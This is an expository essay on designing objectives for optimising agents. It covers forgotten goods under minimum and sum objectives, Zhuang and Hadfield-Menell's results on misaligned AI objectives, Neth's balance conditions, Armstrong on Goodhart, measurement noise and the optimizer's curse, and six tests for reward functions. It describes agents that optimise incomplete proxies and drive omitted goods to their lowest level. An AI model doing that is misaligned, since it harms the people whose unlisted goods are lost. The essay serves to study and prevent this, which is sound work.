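Even a well-chosen function can lead to bad choices if the list of goods is incomplete or the agent measures some of them badly. The strict minimum is especially vulnerable to both problems because its score depends on a single good.

### A good that nobody listed

Suppose an agent has 12 units to divide among three goods, and the true value of the result is min(x, y, z). The best division is (4, 4, 4), which has a value of 4. If the designer forgets the third good and writes min(x, y), the agent chooses (6, 6, 0), which has a value of 0. If the true value were x + y + z and the designer wrote x + y, the agent would still achieve the maximum value of 12.

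Power means fall between these cases. With three goods, (4, 4, 4) scores 4 whatever the exponent r, while (6, 6, 0) scores 4 when r is 1, 2.67 when r is 0.5, and zero when r is zero or less. A longer list reduces the loss from forgetting one good only if r is above zero. If the designer forgets one good out of ten and divides the same total equally among the other nine, the loss is a tenth of the value when r is 0.5, but still all of it when r is zero or less.

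Omitting a good can also do harm when the objective is a sum. A commenter on Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) imagines that true value is x + 2y, the objective is x, and the two goods can't exceed 20 units in total. The agent starts at (2, 10), which is worth 22. It first uses the spare units to reach (10, 10), worth 30, but then replaces y with x until it reaches (20, 0), worth 20. Under a sum, leaving out a good is harmless only if a unit of it uses as much of the limit as a unit of the listed goods and is worth no more.

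### How far true value can fall

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when an agent optimises an objective that leaves out some of the goods that matter. They assume that true value is a continuous function that rises with every good, and that the agent's objective is a continuous function that rises with every good it includes. Each good has a lowest possible level, and a cost function that rises with every good limits which combinations are possible.

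Their first result is that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted good is at its lowest level. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a listed good. The strict minimum doesn't quite fit their assumptions, because increasing a good that is already above the minimum doesn't raise the objective. But the argument still works if the agent uses the freed resources to increase all the listed goods at once.

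Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second result gives a condition for the damage to have no limit. Ignoring the limits on how low each good can fall, the set of states that are affordable and worth at least u must be compact for every level of value u. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worth less than u. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete list eventually pushes true value down to any given level, provided that an omitted good can fall far enough.

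The condition separates the minimum from the sum. If min(x, y, z) is at least u, no good is below u, so with 12 units no good can be above 12 − 2u. Under the sum, x can rise without limit as z falls. Suppose the third good can go down to −100, as a bank balance might. The agent then chooses (56, 56, −100), which is worth −100 under the minimum and still 12 under the sum. (Strictly, the theorem covers the log-sum-exp form of the smooth minimum and not the strict minimum itself.)

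Leaving goods out of an objective can greatly reduce total value, even when value is a simple sum, if each extra unit of a good takes up more of the available resources than the last. In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, a system that recommends content affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality produces about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

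An incomplete objective can produce good results at first. Suppose true value is min(x, y, z) again, the objective omits z, and the agent starts at (1, 1, 10). As the agent moves units from z to x and y, true value rises from 1 to 4 at (4, 4, 4), the best possible result. The agent then continues to (6, 6, 0), where true value is 0. A designer who checked the results only up to (4, 4, 4) would find nothing wrong.

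Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. A proxy is an objective that stands in for what we really value, and the theorem shows that optimising one does harm only if some omitted good can fall far enough. In Neth's example, true value is happiness plus beauty, neither can go below zero, and 2^happiness + 2^beauty can be at most 20. An agent that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is better than 2 of each but worse than 3 of each. Compactness also rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, though neglecting a good can clearly do harm even when value has such a limit.

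Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best state contains more than the minimum of some omitted good, so an agent that optimises the proxy can't reach a best state. Under Actual Balance, the present state contains more than the minimum of some omitted good and is better than any possible state in which that good is at its minimum, so the agent eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

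If true value is the strict minimum of three goods and none can go below zero, Actual Balance holds whenever the agent starts with some of each. Even (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is better than (6, 6, 0). So a designer who believes the goods cannot make up for one another has a strong reason not to let an agent optimise an incomplete list for long.

### Limiting the damage

One remedy is to forbid the agent to change any good that its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that gains on a suitable objective are then real gains, but they accept that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of goods.

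They also consider replacing the objective at regular intervals. Each new objective covers the two goods where an extra unit of resources would add the most and the least value, and the agent leaves the others unchanged. If true value is smooth and has diminishing returns, this process leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that the designer would have to measure every good and its effect on true value, and designers use proxies because they can't do that.

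Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things start to get worse. An agent that started at (1, 1, 10) would then stop close to (4, 4, 4). This requires someone to notice the decline in time, which may be difficult if the effects are delayed.

An objective that includes every good people care about can still lead to a bad outcome if it trades the goods off at the wrong rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider objectives that rise with every good but may get these rates wrong. If the possible amounts are bounded, then for any Pareto optimum, even the one people like least, some objective of this kind leads the agent to it. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist, but they don't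 show that training is likely to produce them.

The minimum tolerates small errors in the relative scale of two goods better than a sum does. Suppose the true value is min(x, y) and there are 12 units to divide between x and y. An agent that maximises min(x, y/1.1) chooses about (5.7, 6.3), which is worth 5.7 instead of 6, while one that maximises 1.1x + y chooses (12, 0), which is worth 0.

### Diminishing returns

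Armstrong argues that an agent can be justified in ignoring something that may well be valuable. He imagines a robot that can spend each turn on the left or on the right. It is 50.1% confident that only turns on the left have value, and 49.9% confident that only turns on the right do. If each turn on the valuable side is worth 1, ten turns on the left have an expected value of 5.01, while five on each side have an expected value of 5, minus whatever the robot loses by moving.

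Diminishing returns change this. If n turns on the valuable side are worth √n, ten turns on the left have an expected value of 1.58, compared with 2.24 for five on each side. Armstrong uses a milder form, in which the value of a further turn falls with the logarithm of the number already spent there, and finds that the robot should keep returning to both sides. He thinks this explains part of our fear of single-minded optimisers. We know that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than a world with both, but we write objectives that treat the two worlds as equally good.

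A proxy is therefore dangerous when real returns diminish but the objective treats them as constant. However, including diminishing returns in the objective protects only the goods the agent has considered. An agent that maximises √x + √y still chooses (6, 6, 0).

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong suggests that an agent could use the mere fact that its proxy is unsafe. If the proxy's errors are equally likely to go either way, the agent can do no better than maximise the proxy. If the agent also knows that maximising the proxy would do worse than some default policy, it can rule out many possible versions of true value, and the best policy may change. The commenter with the example of x + 2y doubts that this is enough, because it doesn't tell the agent when to stop, which depends on how many resources are unused and how much the missing good is worth.

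### Noisy measurements

Suppose an agent has five units each of food and water, but its readings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each reading is right on average, but the smaller of the two is too low by half the average gap between them, as with uncertain outcomes. That gap averages 2/√π, or about 1.13, so the measured minimum is about 0.56 too low on average.

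The bias grows with the number of goods. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces figures that James Smith and Robert Winkler calculated for the highest of several equally good options. The highest estimate is probably too high, so someone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed. Because the errors are symmetrical, the lowest reading is too low by the same amount.

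| Number of equal goods | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias, in standard deviations | −0.56 | −0.85 | −1.03 | −1.16 | −1.54 |

The bias is smaller when the true amounts differ. For three amounts, Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse* gives 0.85 standard deviations if the amounts are equal, 0.54 if they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart. Noise therefore lowers the scores of balanced bundles most. If errors have a standard deviation of 1, the measured minimum averages 4.44 for (5, 5) and 4.6 for (10, 4.6), whose food reading is almost never the lower one, so on average the agent gives the worse bundle the higher score.

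Errors bias the measured minimum less when the readings share them. Suppose each of two readings is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one reading is too low 75% of the time, and the smaller reading is half a unit too low on average. If both errors always go the same way, there is no bias. An agent rewarded for its measured minimum could therefore raise its average score by making the errors more alike, without producing more of either good.

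Noise also affects where the agent puts its effort. Suppose ten goods all have a true level of 5. The agent measures nine of them exactly, but the tenth reads below 5 half the time. If the agent always works on the good with the lowest reading, it at first spends half its effort on the tenth good and about 5.6% on each of the others. The tenth good then builds up a surplus until it rarely reads lowest. Noise would not affect an agent that maximises a sum, because an extra unit of a good is worth the same whatever the reading.

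Some extra effort on a badly measured good may be sensible, since the good could really be scarce, but it is a mistake to treat each reading as exact. The designer can average several readings, and averaging four independent ones halves the standard deviation of the error. The agent can also combine each reading with what it expected beforehand, as Smith and Winkler recommend for estimates of the value of options. If it expected 5, reads 3 and trusts both equally, its new estimate is 4. Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities come from, which is a fair question for a good that nobody has measured before.

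Taking the minimum of these corrected estimates introduces the opposite error, because the minimum of the expected values can be higher than the expected minimum. If the agent knows only that two independent goods each have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the minimum of the estimates is 5 but the expected minimum is 4.44. The agent should use the expected minimum.

### Six tests

Simple comparisons can reveal serious faults in an objective. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine of these functions, they could compare the score for staying parked with the score for driving halfway to the destination and crashing. Seven gave the crash a higher score.

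Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before each function would score staying parked higher than driving. For all nine functions, one of which was for a racing game, this crash rate was higher than the rate they estimated for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States. Even under the strictest function, it was about 2,000 times as high.

All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved well. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may fail in conditions nobody tried. A designer should therefore also test the reward function before training an agent on it. The following tests need only a few invented bundles.

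1. Change a unit. Restate one good in a different unit and adjust its scale to match. If the agent's choice changes, the objective depends on how someone labelled the good, as it did when the supplier counted water in half-days.
2. Change a price. Double the cost of one good. If the agent stops buying it altogether, the objective is too close to a sum for goods that the agent needs together. If the agent keeps exactly the same proportions, the objective is too strict for goods that can partly replace each other.
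3. Add a useless surplus. Compare (5, 5) with (9, 5). If the score falls, the agent has a reason to throw goods away.
4. Offer a tiny gain for a huge loss. See whether the agent would give up (2, 1000) for (2.01, 2.01). If it would, the objective is faulty unless the surplus really is worthless.
5. Replace a sure bundle with a lottery. Offer a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) in place of (4, 4). If the goods are useless apart and the agent accepts, it is averaging the goods before taking the minimum. For other lotteries, find the odds at which the agent changes its mind, as Knox and colleagues did, and ask whether people would accept them.
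6. Remove a good. Delete each good from the objective in turn, find the agent's new choice, and score that choice with the full list. If the score collapses, as it does from 4 to 0 when the agent chooses (6, 6, 0), a good that nobody thought of could do the same damage.
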